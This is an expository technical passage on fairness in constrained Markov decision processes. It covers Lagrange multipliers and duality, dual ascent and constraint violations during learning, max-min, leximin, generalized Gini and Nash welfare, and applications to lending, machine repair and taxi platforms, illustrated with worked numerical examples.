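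In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue for comparing long-run ratios despite this difficulty. In their example, a bank first rejects the only blue applicant and all 100 red ones, then approves all 100 blue applicants and the only red one. The approval rates match at each step, so a measure that adds up the gaps at each step shows no bias. But over both steps, the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones. Xu and colleagues extend the criticism to the measure of Wen and colleagues, but the problem does not arise in that loan model, where everyone applies at every step and the groups never change size.

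A difference of ratios is not an expected return, so standard methods for constrained MDPs do not apply directly. Xu and colleagues derive the gradient of this difference and train a neural network with a penalty on its square. In a simulated lending environment, the difference fell to 0.02, 87.5% lower than for a policy trained on profit alone. Unlike the linear program, this training does not guarantee a global optimum.

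A bank can meet a long-run fairness limit while favoring one group early and the other later. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, therefore limit the gap between groups at every step. If the planning period has a fixed length and the state includes the time step, limiting the gap in loan offers adds two linear constraints per step.

Fairness in lending is hard to measure because a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Among accepted applicants, equal opportunity holds automatically, since they all received loans. Predicting the missing outcomes helps, but prediction errors can make an unfair policy look fair, or the reverse. Suppose the bank wants to compare the shares of creditworthy people in two groups, rejects 50% of one group and 20% of the other, and overestimates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage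 points in both. The measured gap is then off by 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 3 points, although the predictor is equally wrong about both groups. A linear program that uses such data therefore enforces the wrong constraint.

### From a constraint to a weight

Consider a constrained MDP that maximizes one expected return, V₀, while other returns must satisfy Vᵢ ≥ fᵢ. Its Lagrangian is

```
L(μ, λ) = V₀(μ) + Σᵢ λᵢ · ( Vᵢ(μ) − fᵢ ),    λᵢ ≥ 0
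```

where λᵢ is the multiplier of constraint i. Since returns are linear in rewards, L equals the expected return for the single reward r₀ + Σ λᵢrᵢ, minus the constant Σ λᵢfᵢ. For fixed multipliers, maximizing L is an ordinary MDP without constraints.

If a policy meets all the floors, no term in the sum is negative, so L is at least V₀. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore never below the constrained optimum, a result called weak duality. Strong duality means that the two are equal for some multipliers.

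For a single floor f, write best(f) for the constrained optimum. Mixing the optimal occupancy measures for two floors gives one that meets the corresponding mixture of the floors, so best is a concave function. It cannot increase as f rises. Some straight line therefore touches its graph at the chosen floor and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of this line −λ. Every policy then satisfies

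```
V₀(μ) ≤ best(V₁(μ)) ≤ best(f) − λ · ( V₁(μ) − f )
```

and moving the last term to the left gives L(μ, λ) ≤ best(f). With several constraints, a plane takes the place of the line. In a finite MDP the graph of best consists of finitely many flat pieces, so a finite slope always exists. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves under additional conditions that there is no gap in models with countably many states either. The argument depends on mixing occupancy measures, so it can fail when the controller observes the state only partially and has limited memory.

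Strong duality also restricts the optimal policy μ*. Since V₀(μ*) ≤ L(μ*, λ) ≤ best(f) = V₀(μ*), all three quantities are equal, so every product λᵢ(Vᵢ(μ*) − fᵢ) must be zero. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality.

In the two-district example, the best sum is 1.8 − 0.8f for any floor f between 0 and 1 under stakeholder 1's value, so the multiplier is 0.8 throughout. The Lagrangian at f = 0.4 is

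```
V₁ + V₂ + 0.8 · (V₁ − 0.4) = 1.8V₁ + V₂ − 0.32
```

The guarantee adds 0.8 to the weight on stakeholder 1's reward, so the stakeholders' implicit weights are 1.8 and 1. Maximizing Nash welfare also implies weights, but they depend on the stakeholders' values instead of a threshold.

In the loan model, the multiplier λ of the gap constraint adds a bonus to the bank's reward for every offer to a minority applicant and subtracts a penalty for every offer to a majority applicant. Minority applicants make up 29% of the simulated population, so the bonus is λ/0.29, or 3.4λ, and the penalty is λ/0.71, or 1.4λ. A minority applicant and a majority applicant with identical credit records can therefore receive different decisions. In the small linear program, the bank lost about 0.01 of reward as the gap shrank by 0.25, an average loss of 0.04 per unit of gap. Since the best reward is concave in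 the cap, λ at the tightest cap is at least this average, although the published rewards are rounded too coarsely for a precise figure.

### Why the weights do not select the policy

An ordinary MDP solver given the weights 1.8 and 1 cannot single out the constrained policy, because every frontier policy satisfies 1.8V₁ + V₂ = 1.8 and so they all tie. The solver may return "never leave", which exceeds the floor but for which V₁ + V₂ is only 1, or "leave at once", which gives stakeholder 1 nothing. Only the floor and complementary slackness determine the values (0.4, 1.08). The same happens whenever the constrained optimum is a mixture of deterministic policies with different values, because those policies must tie at the right weights.

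This causes trouble for dual ascent, a popular method that searches for the multiplier. (The name fits minimization problems. Here the multiplier moves downhill on the maximum of L.) At each step it solves the MDP with the current weights and then adjusts the multiplier according to the violation:

```
λ  ←  max( 0,  λ + η · (f − V₁) )
```

where η is the step size. The appeal is speed, because each step requires only a standard MDP solver. But in the two districts, any λ below 0.8 makes "leave at once" optimal, and any λ above 0.8 makes "never leave" optimal. With η = 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.04 after the first policy and falls by 0.06 after the second. Starting from zero, it climbs to 0.8 and then circles between 0.76 and 0.84 forever. The latest policy is always one of the two extremes.

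The average of the policies does converge. The multiplier stays bounded, so its upward and downward moves must balance in the long run, which requires three rounds of "leave at once" for every two of "never leave". Averaging the occupancies gives m = 0.06, the constrained optimum. After 1,000 steps, stakeholder 1's average value is already about 0.392. Averaging the action probabilities instead would give stakeholder 1 only about 0.06. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) uses the equivalent lottery, which draws one of the past policies at random and follows it throughout.

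The method also needs an upper limit for the multiplier, and a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare provides one. Suppose such a policy has objective value V̄ and exceeds every floor by at least ξ. Its Lagrangian is at least V̄ + ξ · Σ λᵢ and at most the constrained optimum, so

```
Σᵢ λᵢ ≤ (constrained optimum − V̄) / ξ
```

In the two districts, "never leave" has a sum of 1 and exceeds the floor by 0.6. The bound is (1.48 − 1)/0.6 = 0.8, which equals the multiplier. When the slack is small, the bound can become very large, and learning gets harder. Buckley and colleagues estimate an unknown MDP from samples and show that, if the final policy must satisfy every constraint exactly, the number of samples their method needs grows with the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack quadruples the number. This factor disappears if small violations are acceptable.

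### Violations while learning

The swings are harmless for a planner who computes in simulation and deploys only the average, but they matter when a system learns by acting. If each step of dual ascent were a real episode in the two districts, stakeholder 1 would get nothing in about 60% of those episodes.

Many theoretical guarantees hide this because they sum signed violations, so a surplus in one episode cancels a shortfall in another. In the example, three shortfalls of 0.4 cancel two surpluses of 0.6. If only the shortfalls count, the total is about 240 after 1,000 episodes and grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

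*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) stops the swings with the augmented Lagrangian, which also penalizes the square of the violation. This makes the objective curved, which removes the tie along the frontier. With a step size of 1 and a known model, the two-district example takes three rounds. Stakeholder 1's value is 0 in the first two, while the multiplier rises to 0.8, and exactly 0.4 from the third on. When the model is unknown, the method's total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. However, the problem to solve in each round is harder, and a strictly safe policy must be known in advance.

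*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) presents a later algorithm that requires a safe policy to exist but does not need to be given one. It adds a small reward for randomness in the policy and a small quadratic term in the multipliers. With these terms the problem has a unique solution, and the individual policies approach it instead of circling it. The total shortfall again grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

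Both algorithms can still violate constraints early on. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) removes these violations for problems with several objectives. Its method uses the highest plausible rewards to encourage exploration and the highest plausible costs to stay safe. With high probability, every policy it executes satisfies the constraints, and the policy it returns, derived from the average of the occupancy measures, approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T after T episodes. The learner must start with a policy that strictly satisfies all constraints. If none is known, the learner can find one, but the search incurs a total violation that doesn't grow with T. The constraints apply to each policy's expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed a limit on total cost.

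A lender has a safe starting policy in principle, since approving applicants at random treats the groups equally. Wen and colleagues lend at random to learn an unknown loan model, then solve for the best fair policy. In their experiment, 100 random episodes out of 1,000 were enough to keep the gap within its limit throughout. Their theorem requires far more random episodes, since its formula for episodes of 50 steps contains the factor 128 × 50⁴, which is 800 million.

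### Are multipliers moral weights?

The weights 1.8 and 1 reflect what the crew can do, because it can produce 1.8 units of V₂ by giving up one unit of V₁. They don't show that the planner considers stakeholder 1 to be 1.8 times as important. If staying in B earned stakeholder 2 three units per step instead of two, the frontier would be 2.7V₁ + V₂ = 2.7. The same floor of 0.4 would then have a multiplier of 1.7, and stakeholder 1's weight would rise to 2.7 even though no one's moral views had changed. In the lending study, the multiplier likewise depends on the assumed harm of a denial, which the researchers chose by intuition.

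The multiplier also depends on the units of reward. If we count stakeholder 1's rewards in half-units, the equivalent floor is 0.8, and the multiplier drops from 0.8 to 0.4 even though the policy is the same. If the planner also sums the values in the new units, the crew never leaves A, the floor does not bind, and the multiplier is zero.

The multiplier does not indicate how generous a guarantee is. Floors of 0.1 and 0.9 both have a multiplier of 0.8, although the first leads to the values (0.1, 1.62) and the second to (0.9, 0.18). The multiplier is not unique at the ends of the frontier. Any number from 0 to 0.8 is valid for a floor of 0, and any number from 0.8 upward is valid for a floor of 1, where the slack bound does not apply because no policy exceeds the floor. In larger MDPs the frontier usually has more corners, and the multiplier can jump when the floor passes one of them.

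A guarantee can still matter when its multiplier is zero. Suppose stakeholder 2 has a floor of 1.0. The policy with values (0.4, 1.08) exceeds that floor, so the floor's multiplier is zero. If someone later raises stakeholder 1's floor to 0.5, the guarantee prevents the planner from cutting stakeholder 2 to 0.9 unnoticed. Instead, the program becomes infeasible, which shows that the two floors conflict.

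The multiplier also depends on which aim is the objective and which is the constraint. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes a non-profit lender that pursues another goal subject to a minimum profit. In the two districts, maximizing V₁ subject to a sum of at least 1.48 gives the same policy, but the multiplier is now 1/0.8 = 1.25.

Planners should still report each multiplier as the rate at which tightening its constraint lowers the objective. When stakeholder 1's floor rises by 0.1, stakeholder 1 gains 0.1 and stakeholder 2 loses 0.18, a net loss of 0.08. Whoever set the floor can decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable and revise the floor if it is not. In a program with many standards, like Arizona's, the multipliers also show which standard the department could relax slightly to save the most money.

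Multipliers also make the result easier to audit. An auditor who receives the policy and the multiplier 0.8 can solve an ordinary MDP with weights 1.8 and 1, find a maximum of 1.8, and subtract 0.8 times the floor of 0.4 to get 1.48. By weak duality, no policy that meets the floor can have a sum above this limit, and the proposed policy reaches it. A wrong multiplier still gives a valid but looser limit, such as 1.6 for a multiplier of 1. If readers will use the multiplier to predict the effect of changing the floor, the report should state its units and the range of floors over which it holds. Here, the sum falls by 0.8 per unit increase in the floor, for floors between 0 and 1.

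## Machine repair for many owners: max-min, leximin and Gini welfare

It is hard to set a minimum for a stakeholder's value before knowing what the system can achieve. The planner can instead maximize a welfare function, which combines the stakeholders' values into one number. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) does this for machines that share a repair budget. Each machine costs more to run as it ages, a replacement makes it new again, and the budget limits the number of replacements per step. If the machines are in different regions of a power or telephone network, a policy that minimizes total cost could leave one region with most of the failures.

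The model is a weakly coupled MDP, which consists of several smaller MDPs, here one per machine, each with its own states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The machines affect each other only through a shared limit on the resources their actions use at each step. Each machine's owner is a stakeholder, whose value is that machine's expected return. The whole system is still one MDP, so the flow equations apply to it, but its state must list the condition of every machine. Seven machines with three conditions each have 3⁷ = 2,187 joint states.

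### Raising the lowest value

Max-min welfare is the lowest stakeholder value. The minimum of several values is not linear in the occupancies, but a linear program can maximize it with one extra variable, z:

```
maximize    z
subject to  Vᵢ(μ) ≥ z   for every stakeholder i
            flow equations, μ ≥ 0
```

The program raises z, a lower bound on every stakeholder's value, as far as possible, so at the optimum z equals the lowest value. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) uses this formulation for fixed-length episodes. With n stakeholders there are n new constraints, so some optimal solution has at most n more positive variables. One of these is z, so the corresponding policy needs at most n − 1 extra actions.

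In the two-district example, return moves only waste time, so the values are (1 − 10m, 18m), where m is the occupancy of moving from A. As m grows, the first value falls and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at m = 1/28. Each stakeholder then gets 9/14, or about 0.64. The total occupancy of A is 19/28, so the crew leaves A with probability 1/19 at each step and then stays in B. The values sum to 1.29, compared with 1.8 for the policy that gives stakeholder 1 nothing.

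The multipliers of the n constraints sum to one, because z has the coefficient 1 − Σλᵢ in the Lagrangian and the maximum over z would otherwise be infinite. In the example they are 9/14 and 5/14, again in the ratio of 1.8 to 1. Using them as weights also shows that the solution is optimal, since the lowest value can never exceed a weighted average of the values, and (9/14)V₁ + (5/14)V₂ is at most 9/14 for every policy.

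Like the sum of the values, max-min welfare depends on the units. If we count stakeholder 1's rewards in half-units, the crew leaves A with probability 1/10, and the values in the original units are 0.47 and 0.95.

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) shows that with discounted rewards the fair policy can depend on the starting state, so a planner who solves the problem again later may want to abandon the original plan. This happens in the two-district example. Once the crew is in B, a planner who solves the problem again finds that the crew should go back to A with probability 2/11 at each step. If the planner always follows the latest solution, the crew travels back and forth, and the values from the original start are about (0.80, 0.25), which leaves the worse-off stakeholder with less than the 0.64 the original plan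 gives. The planner therefore has to solve the program once and stick to the result. With long-run average rewards, the problem disappears in systems that can get from any state to any other, because the best achievable averages no longer depend on the starting state.

### Leximin: what to do after the minimum

A max-min program can return a policy that is not Pareto optimal. Suppose a third stakeholder lives in a remote district served by a different crew and has a value of 0.5 whatever our crew does. The lowest value then cannot exceed 0.5, so every policy that gives stakeholders 1 and 2 at least 0.5 is optimal. Under one such policy, the crew shuttles between A and B so often that travel takes up half its discounted time outside A, and the values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The 1/19 rule gives (9/14, 9/14, 0.5), which is better for stakeholders 1 and 2 and no worse for the third, but both policies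 are optimal for the max-min program because their lowest value is the same.

Minimizing inequality would be no improvement, because the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, is zero for the wasteful policy and positive for the better one. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) explains that minimizing the index does not generally give a Pareto-optimal result, because the index divides by the total.

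Leximin repairs max-min by going on to the second-lowest value, then the third-lowest, and so on. This takes a sequence of linear programs. Each round solves

```
maximize    z
subject to  Vᵢ(μ) ≥ z    for every i whose value is still open
            Vᵢ(μ) ≥ vᵢ   for every i whose value is fixed at vᵢ
            flow equations, μ ≥ 0
```

and then fixes the value of everyone who cannot get more than the optimal z.

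A reliable way to test whether stakeholder j's value is fixed at z is to maximize Vⱼ while holding z at its optimum and keeping all the constraints. The value is fixed if the maximum is z, and can still be raised if the maximum is higher. Checking who receives exactly z in the solution the solver returns is not enough, because in the example that could be all three stakeholders, and the procedure would stop at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

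Each round fixes at least one value. If, for each open stakeholder, some optimal policy gave that person more than z, then the average of these policies' occupancy measures would satisfy all the constraints and give every open stakeholder more than z, so z would not be the maximum.

The multipliers make the extra tests unnecessary. By complementary slackness, a constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality in every optimal solution, so that stakeholder's value is fixed. The multipliers of the open stakeholders sum to one, so at least one is positive. Each round therefore fixes at least one value, and the procedure takes at most n linear programs. A stakeholder with a zero multiplier may also have a fixed value, but overlooking it does no harm because the next round will stop at the same z and it can be fixed then. In the example, round one gives stakeholder 3 a multiplier of one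 and fixes its value at 0.5. Round two gives the other two stakeholders a value of 9/14 each, with multipliers 9/14 and 5/14, so both values are fixed. An implementation needs a small tolerance because solvers round.

The leximin result is always Pareto optimal, but it gives the worse-off absolute priority. A gain of 0.001 for the owner with the lowest value justifies any loss to owners with higher values, as long as they stay above that owner.

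### Generalized Gini welfare

Generalized Gini welfare allows such tradeoffs. Write V₍₁₎ ≤ V₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ V₍ₙ₎ for the stakeholder values sorted from lowest to highest. Then

```
G(V) = w₁V₍₁₎ + w₂V₍₂₎ + … + wₙV₍ₙ₎,    w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0
```

with weights that sum to one. The weights belong to ranks, so whoever is worst off gets the largest one. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer choose this function, which they take from the economist John Weymark, because it satisfies three requirements if the weights are positive and strictly decreasing. A Pareto improvement raises it, swapping two people's values leaves it unchanged, and so does nothing to favor anyone by name, and a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises it, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. Equal weights give the average value, and putting all the weight on the lowest value gives max-min. Leximin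 is the limit in which each weight becomes vastly larger than the next.

G can be maximized with a linear program even though the sorted order depends on the policy. Matching the largest weights with the lowest values gives the smallest total of any matching, so G is the minimum of n! weighted sums, one for each way of assigning the weights to the stakeholders. G is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions. The direct program maximizes z subject to z being at most each of these sums. Mandal and Gan use this version, and their planning time grows as n to a power proportional to n. They treat it as practical only when the number of stakeholders is a small constant.

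A compact program avoids the factorial. Let Lₖ be the sum of the k lowest values. Then

```
G(V) = Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁) · Lₖ,    with wₙ₊₁ = 0
```

because the j-th lowest value appears in Lⱼ, Lⱼ₊₁ and so on up to Lₙ, and the differences add up to wⱼ. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) uses the same rewriting. It remains to express Lₖ without sorting:

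```
Lₖ = max over t of [ k·t − Σᵢ max(0, t − Vᵢ) ]
```

For any t, the total shortfall below t is at least the shortfall of the k lowest stakeholders, which is at least kt − Lₖ, so the bracket is at most Lₖ. When t equals the k-th lowest value, only the k lowest can fall short and their shortfalls sum to kt − Lₖ, so the bracket equals Lₖ. For the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 with k = 2, the bracket at t = 0.5 is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, the sum of the two lowest values. At t = 0.4 and t = 1 it is 0.6.

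The planner is maximizing anyway, so the solver can choose t as well. With a threshold tₖ for each k and a shortfall dᵢₖ for each stakeholder and each k, the program is

```
maximize    Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁) · ( k·tₖ − Σᵢ dᵢₖ )
subject to  dᵢₖ ≥ tₖ − Vᵢ(μ),   dᵢₖ ≥ 0   for all i and k
            flow equations, μ ≥ 0
```

This works only because the weights never increase with rank. If they did, a coefficient would be negative, and the solver would lower the bracketed term instead of raising it. In *Multi-objective Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017) credit the program to Ogryczak and Śliwiński and state it for costs, with the signs reversed. They use it to balance wear across a battery's cells.

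Tu and colleagues derive a slightly smaller program from an assignment problem, which matches weights to stakeholders so that the sum of the products wᵢVⱼ is as low as possible. The dual of this problem has one variable αᵢ per weight and one variable βⱼ per stakeholder. The program maximizes Σαᵢ + Σβⱼ subject to αᵢ + βⱼ ≤ wᵢVⱼ for all pairs (i, j).

| Stakeholders | Constraints, one per ordering | Constraints, either compact program | Extra variables, thresholds and shortfalls | Extra variables, assignment dual |
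|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | n! | n² | n² + n | 2n |
| 5 | 120 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 100 | 110 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 400 | 420 | 40 |

The counts exclude the flow equations and nonnegativity constraints. The ordering version needs only one extra variable, but it is still impractical with 20 stakeholders.

### Why the policy jumps

With two stakeholders there is a single choice to make, the weight w on the worse-off, which lies between 0.5 and 1. In the two districts, stakeholder 1 is the worse-off one when m is above 1/28, and welfare there is

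```
w(1 − 10m) + (1 − w)·18m = w + (18 − 28w)·m
```

This rises with m if w is below 18/28 = 9/14 and falls if w is above it. When m is below 1/28, stakeholder 2 is worse off, and welfare rises with m for every allowed w. The best policy is therefore "leave at once", with values (0, 1.8), if w is below 9/14, and the equal split, with values (9/14, 9/14), if w is above it. At w = 9/14, these two points and all points between them tie.

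At w = 0.64 stakeholder 1 gets nothing, and at w = 0.65 both stakeholders get the same value. No weight makes a compromise such as (0.4, 1.08) the unique optimum, though a floor of 0.4 produces it. Gini welfare is concave and piecewise linear, so on a straight frontier its maximum is at an end or at the kink where the stakeholders' ranking changes. Larger MDPs usually have frontiers with more corners, so the jumps may be smaller, but the policy still changes in steps as w varies.

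A planner who uses weight w accepts a loss of up to w/(1 − w) for the better-off in exchange for one unit for the worse-off. At w = 9/14 this rate is 1.8, which equals the amount of V₂ the crew has to give up per unit of V₁. Asking people what rate they would accept is therefore more informative than asking them for weights between 0 and 1.

Even a carefully chosen weight can lead to a very different outcome when the rewards change. With w = 0.7, both stakeholders get 9/14. If the crew's work in B improves so that each step there is worth three units instead of two, the critical weight rises to 27/37, or about 0.73. The best policy is then to leave at once, and stakeholder 1 gets nothing because the crew got better at serving stakeholder 2. Small differences in how the Gini weights are defined can matter as much. Busa-Fekete and colleagues recover the classic Gini index with weights of 3/4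 and 1/4 for two people, while the formula in the 2022 rankings paper gives 2/3 and 1/3 after scaling. In the improved example, the 3/4 and 1/4 weights lead to equal values, while the 2/3 and 1/3 weights give stakeholder 1 nothing.

A planner should therefore solve the program for a range of weights and compare the resulting values before choosing one. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, automate a similar process by training one neural network on many weight vectors, so that users can pick from a set of fair policies afterward. They also prove that every Gini-optimal policy maximizes some ordinary weighted sum. The equal split does so with weights 9/14 and 5/14, but it ties with the rest of the frontier, so a method that keeps one deterministic policy per weighted sum would miss it. If the planner wants the policy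 to respond gradually to the tradeoff, a floor or a curved welfare function such as Nash welfare works better.

### Identical machines

For machines of the same type, the choice of weights does not matter. Suppose all machines have the same transition probabilities and rewards, use the same resources, and start from a joint distribution that stays the same when we swap their labels. Tu and colleagues prove that the planner can then achieve the highest possible Gini welfare, for any weights, by maximizing the average value over policies that do not depend on the labels. Under such a policy, swapping two machines' conditions also swaps their chances of replacement.

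The proof averages occupancy measures. Suppose a policy with the highest average value gives two owners 16 and 12. The same policy with the labels swapped gives them 12 and 16. The average of the two occupancy measures is also in the occupancy polytope, so it belongs to some stationary policy, and that policy gives both owners 14. With N machines, the proof averages over all N! relabelings, and every owner gets the mean. Gini welfare cannot exceed the mean, because it gives larger weights to lower values, and it equals the mean when all values are equal. Since no policy has a higher mean, the policy obtained by averaging maximizes Gini welfare.

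Fairness between identical owners therefore does not reduce total value. In the two districts, it lowers total value by 0.51 because the rewards differ and the crew starts in A. The theorem covers only expected values, so in a single run one machine may still break down more than another.

When the machines' labels do not matter, the planner needs to know only how many machines are in each condition. For seven machines with three conditions, this reduces 2,187 joint states to 36. Tu and colleagues timed the full Gini linear program and the count-based one, with one replacement allowed per step. The full program had 2,236 constraints and 17,510 variables and took about 14 minutes in total. The count-based program had 36 constraints and 144 variables. Solving it took 0.16 seconds, but preparing the transition data took more than three minutes.

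For larger fleets they trained a neural network that receives the share of machines in each condition and outputs priorities for replacement. They compared it with simpler rules in two cost settings. In one, running costs rise exponentially with age and eventually exceed the cost of a replacement. In the other, they rise quadratically and a replacement always costs more than a step of running. Each weight was half the one before, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the highest conceivable score was 20. These are the Gini scores for five machines:

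| Policy | Exponential costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum from the linear program | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Network trained on counts, two to five machines | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Network trained on counts, five machines only | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | 12.83 | 14.73 |
| Replace each machine in turn | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Best immediate reward | 12.08 | 6.70 |
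| Oldest first | 10.01 | 9.25 |
| Random | 8.95 | 11.98 |

The Whittle index ranks machines by the price per replacement at which replacing now and waiting are equally good. It maximizes total value only approximately, but it treats identical machines alike, and with quadratic costs it nearly matches the optimum. Rules that sound fair do worse. Replacing the machines in strict rotation gives every owner the same number of replacements, but many come at the wrong time. Replacing the oldest machine first helps whoever is worst off at the moment, but it makes replacements that are not worth their cost. With quadratic costs, the shortsighted rule scores about 6.7, the same total as a machine left in its worst condition, which earns a third of the maximum reward.

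### A platform and its taxis

Many shared systems also have an operator with aims of its own. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, add a "major" process for the operator to the "minor" processes of the participants. For example, a taxi platform sees the waiting ride requests and sets prices, which affect every driver. The objective is the platform's value plus a multiple of the drivers' welfare. If the drivers are identical and the platform's rewards and transitions do not depend on which driver does what, the planner can again replace welfare with the drivers' average value and search among policies that do not depend on the drivers' labels.

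The result covers any welfare function that is concave, never falls when someone gains, does not depend on who gets which value, and equals c when everyone has the value c. The last condition keeps welfare in the same units as the platform's value, so the two can be added. Max-min and Gini welfare qualify, and Nash welfare does after taking the n-th root of the product. Counting the drivers who earn more than some minimum does not qualify, because the count is not concave. Giving extra weight to particular drivers does not qualify either, because welfare then depends on who gets which value.

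The researchers tested the approach in a simulator based on New York taxi records, with 15 zones and 60 to 300 taxis. Their network scored 19% to 26% higher on the combined objective than a method that also learned prices but assigned taxis by looking only one step ahead. A rule that prioritized the lowest-earning drivers scored far lower than the network, at 260 against 421 with 60 taxis. That comparison is weak evidence about the rule itself, because the rule ran with a fixed price well above the network's average.

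A further experiment on four Midtown zones tested ways of choosing individual taxis under a policy based on counts, which specifies how many taxis go where but not which ones. When the researchers always chose the lowest-numbered taxis, average earnings stayed about the same but Gini welfare fell clearly. When they chose at random among taxis in the same situation, Gini welfare stayed close to average earnings, at 70.6 against 72.2 for ten taxis. In theory the two should be equal, and the remaining gap is probably chance variation in the simulated earnings. An operator who solves the reduced problem but then assigns work by employee number therefore loses the fairness guarantee.

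### When the machines differ

The symmetry argument fails when some machines wear out faster than others. Tu and colleagues leave mixed populations to future work and suggest grouping participants into a few types. This would keep the symmetry within each type but again require deciding how to weigh one type against another.

An older technique, decomposition, works for machines of any kind but gives a bound rather than an exact solution. Hawkins developed it for such problems in 2003 with Lagrange multipliers, and Adelman and Mersereau analyzed its bounds in 2008. It replaces the limit of b replacements at every step with a limit of b on average. Each machine j then has its own occupancy measure μⱼ with its own flow equations, and only one constraint links them:

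```
Σ over machines j and conditions s of μⱼ(s, replace) ≤ b
```

For seven machines, each with three conditions and two actions, the relaxed program has 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 occupancies instead of 17,496. Its optimum is at least as high as the true one, because every policy that meets the replacement limit at each step also meets it on average. The solution may not be usable directly, since it can require three replacements in one step and none in the next.

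When the objective is total value, the multiplier of the shared constraint subtracts a fixed amount for each replacement, and the problem splits into a separate small MDP for each machine. Gini welfare is not a sum over machines, so this classical method does not apply directly. But each owner's value is linear in that machine's occupancies, so the planner can add the compact Gini constraints to the relaxed program and solve it as one linear program. Its optimum is an upper bound on the Gini welfare of every policy that is feasible in the original problem. If a simple rule for a mixed fleet comes within 2% of that bound, no other policy can improve on it by much more than 2%.

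## Nash welfare: the convex program and the axioms behind it

Nash welfare is the product of the stakeholders' values. Doubling one stakeholder's rewards doubles this product for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Under max-min and Gini welfare, the ranking can change with the units used for each stakeholder's rewards. Mandal and Gan prove that only the product, or an increasing function of it, satisfies four axioms that they think any fair objective should meet.

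### The four axioms

A welfare measure assigns a number to each policy, given everyone's rewards. In plain words, the axioms are:

- Pareto optimality: a policy that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone scores higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each stakeholder's values under them.
- Anonymity: swapping the stakeholders' reward functions does not change the score.
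- Continuity: if a policy's score lies between those of two others, some mixture of the other two's occupancy measures has exactly that score.

| Welfare measure | Pareto | Ratios | Anonymity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Max-min | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gini, positive and strictly decreasing weights | yes | no | yes | yes |

Max-min fails the Pareto axiom, as the case of the remote third district showed. It also fails the ratio axiom. Suppose policy P gives two stakeholders (0.5, 0.5) and policy Q gives them (0.75, 0.375). Max-min ranks P higher. Now multiply stakeholder 2's rewards by four, so that P gives (0.5, 2) and Q gives (0.75, 1.5). Each stakeholder's ratio between P and Q is unchanged, but max-min now ranks Q higher. The product is higher for Q in both cases.

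Gini welfare also reverses its ranking in this example, unless the weight on the better-off person is exactly 1/3, in which case P and Q tie under both scalings. Multiplying by two instead of four then breaks the tie in favor of Q, which also violates the axiom. (Mandal and Gan use another example for this weight, but Gini welfare prefers the same policy both times there, so it does not prove the point.)

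With two stakeholders, the axioms leave only the product as a way to rank pairs of values. Going from (4, 4) to (8, 2) doubles the first value and halves the second, and so does going from (2, 8) to (4, 4). If (8, 2) were better than (4, 4), the ratio axiom would make (4, 4) better than (2, 8), so (8, 2) would be better than (2, 8). But (8, 2) and (2, 8) differ only in who gets which value, so anonymity makes them equally good. Assuming that (8, 2) is worse than (4, 4) leads to the same contradiction, so the two pairs, which both have the product 16, must tie. In the same way, any two positive values tie with the equal split that has the same product, and the Pareto axiom ranks equal splits by size.

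Mandal and Gan's proof covers any number of stakeholders and adapts Kaneko and Nakamura's 1979 proof for one-off choices. It assumes that all values are positive. It also assumes that every state has at least four actions, because it compares four policies, each of which always takes one action that the others never take.

### What the ratio axiom assumes

The usual axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives is much weaker than Mandal and Gan's version. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states it as the condition that the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on how people evaluate those two outcomes. Max-min and Gini welfare both satisfy this condition. Mandal and Gan's version also rules out comparing one person's value with another's, which is necessary for identifying the worst-off person. The theorem therefore shows that a planner who refuses to compare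 values between people, and accepts the other axioms, has to use the product, not that max-min and Gini welfare are unfair.

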